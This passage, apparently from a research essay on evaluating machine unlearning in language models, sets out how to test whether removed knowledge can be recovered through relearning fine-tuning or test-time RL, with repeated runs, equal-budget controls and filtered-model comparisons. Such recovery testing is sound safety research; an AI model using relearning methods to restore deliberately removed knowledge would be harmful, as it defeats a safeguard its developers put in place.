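The developer should also repeat the unlearning several times, because a single run, which is all that Zhao and colleagues had for each model and algorithm, may be unusually durable or fragile. If three runs all resist recovery, the true share of runs that fail could still be as high as 63%, with 95% confidence, compared with 26% if ten runs all resist. The developer should repeat the relearning too, since its results can also vary widely. For one method at one learning rate, Rosati and colleagues measured an average of 223 steps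 with a standard deviation of 248. When results vary this much, the fastest recovery is more relevant to safety than the average.

Every recovery result needs a control with an equal budget. For test-time RL, the control is the frozen model. For relearning, it is the original model given the same fine-tuning, a comparison Deeb and Roger built into their recovery rate. The developer should choose the range of learning rates and the maximum number of steps in advance, and report general ability before and after training, so that a model damaged by the training is not mistaken for one whose unlearning held up.

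The most informative comparison is with a model that never trained on the data, but it is also the hardest to get, because nobody will retrain a frontier model just to evaluate unlearning. If the facts are invented, any existing model can serve as the control, but the birthday experiment suggests that invented facts can make unlearning look more durable than it is. A better compromise is to test the method on smaller models that have been trained both with and without the data, such as the unfiltered and filtered models released by O'Brien and colleagues. A developer could apply the unlearning method to the unfiltered model, then fine-tune the unlearned and filtered models on the same text and compare how fast they learn it. If the unlearned model needs only a tenth as many steps, the developer should say that the method suppresses the knowledge rather than removes it.
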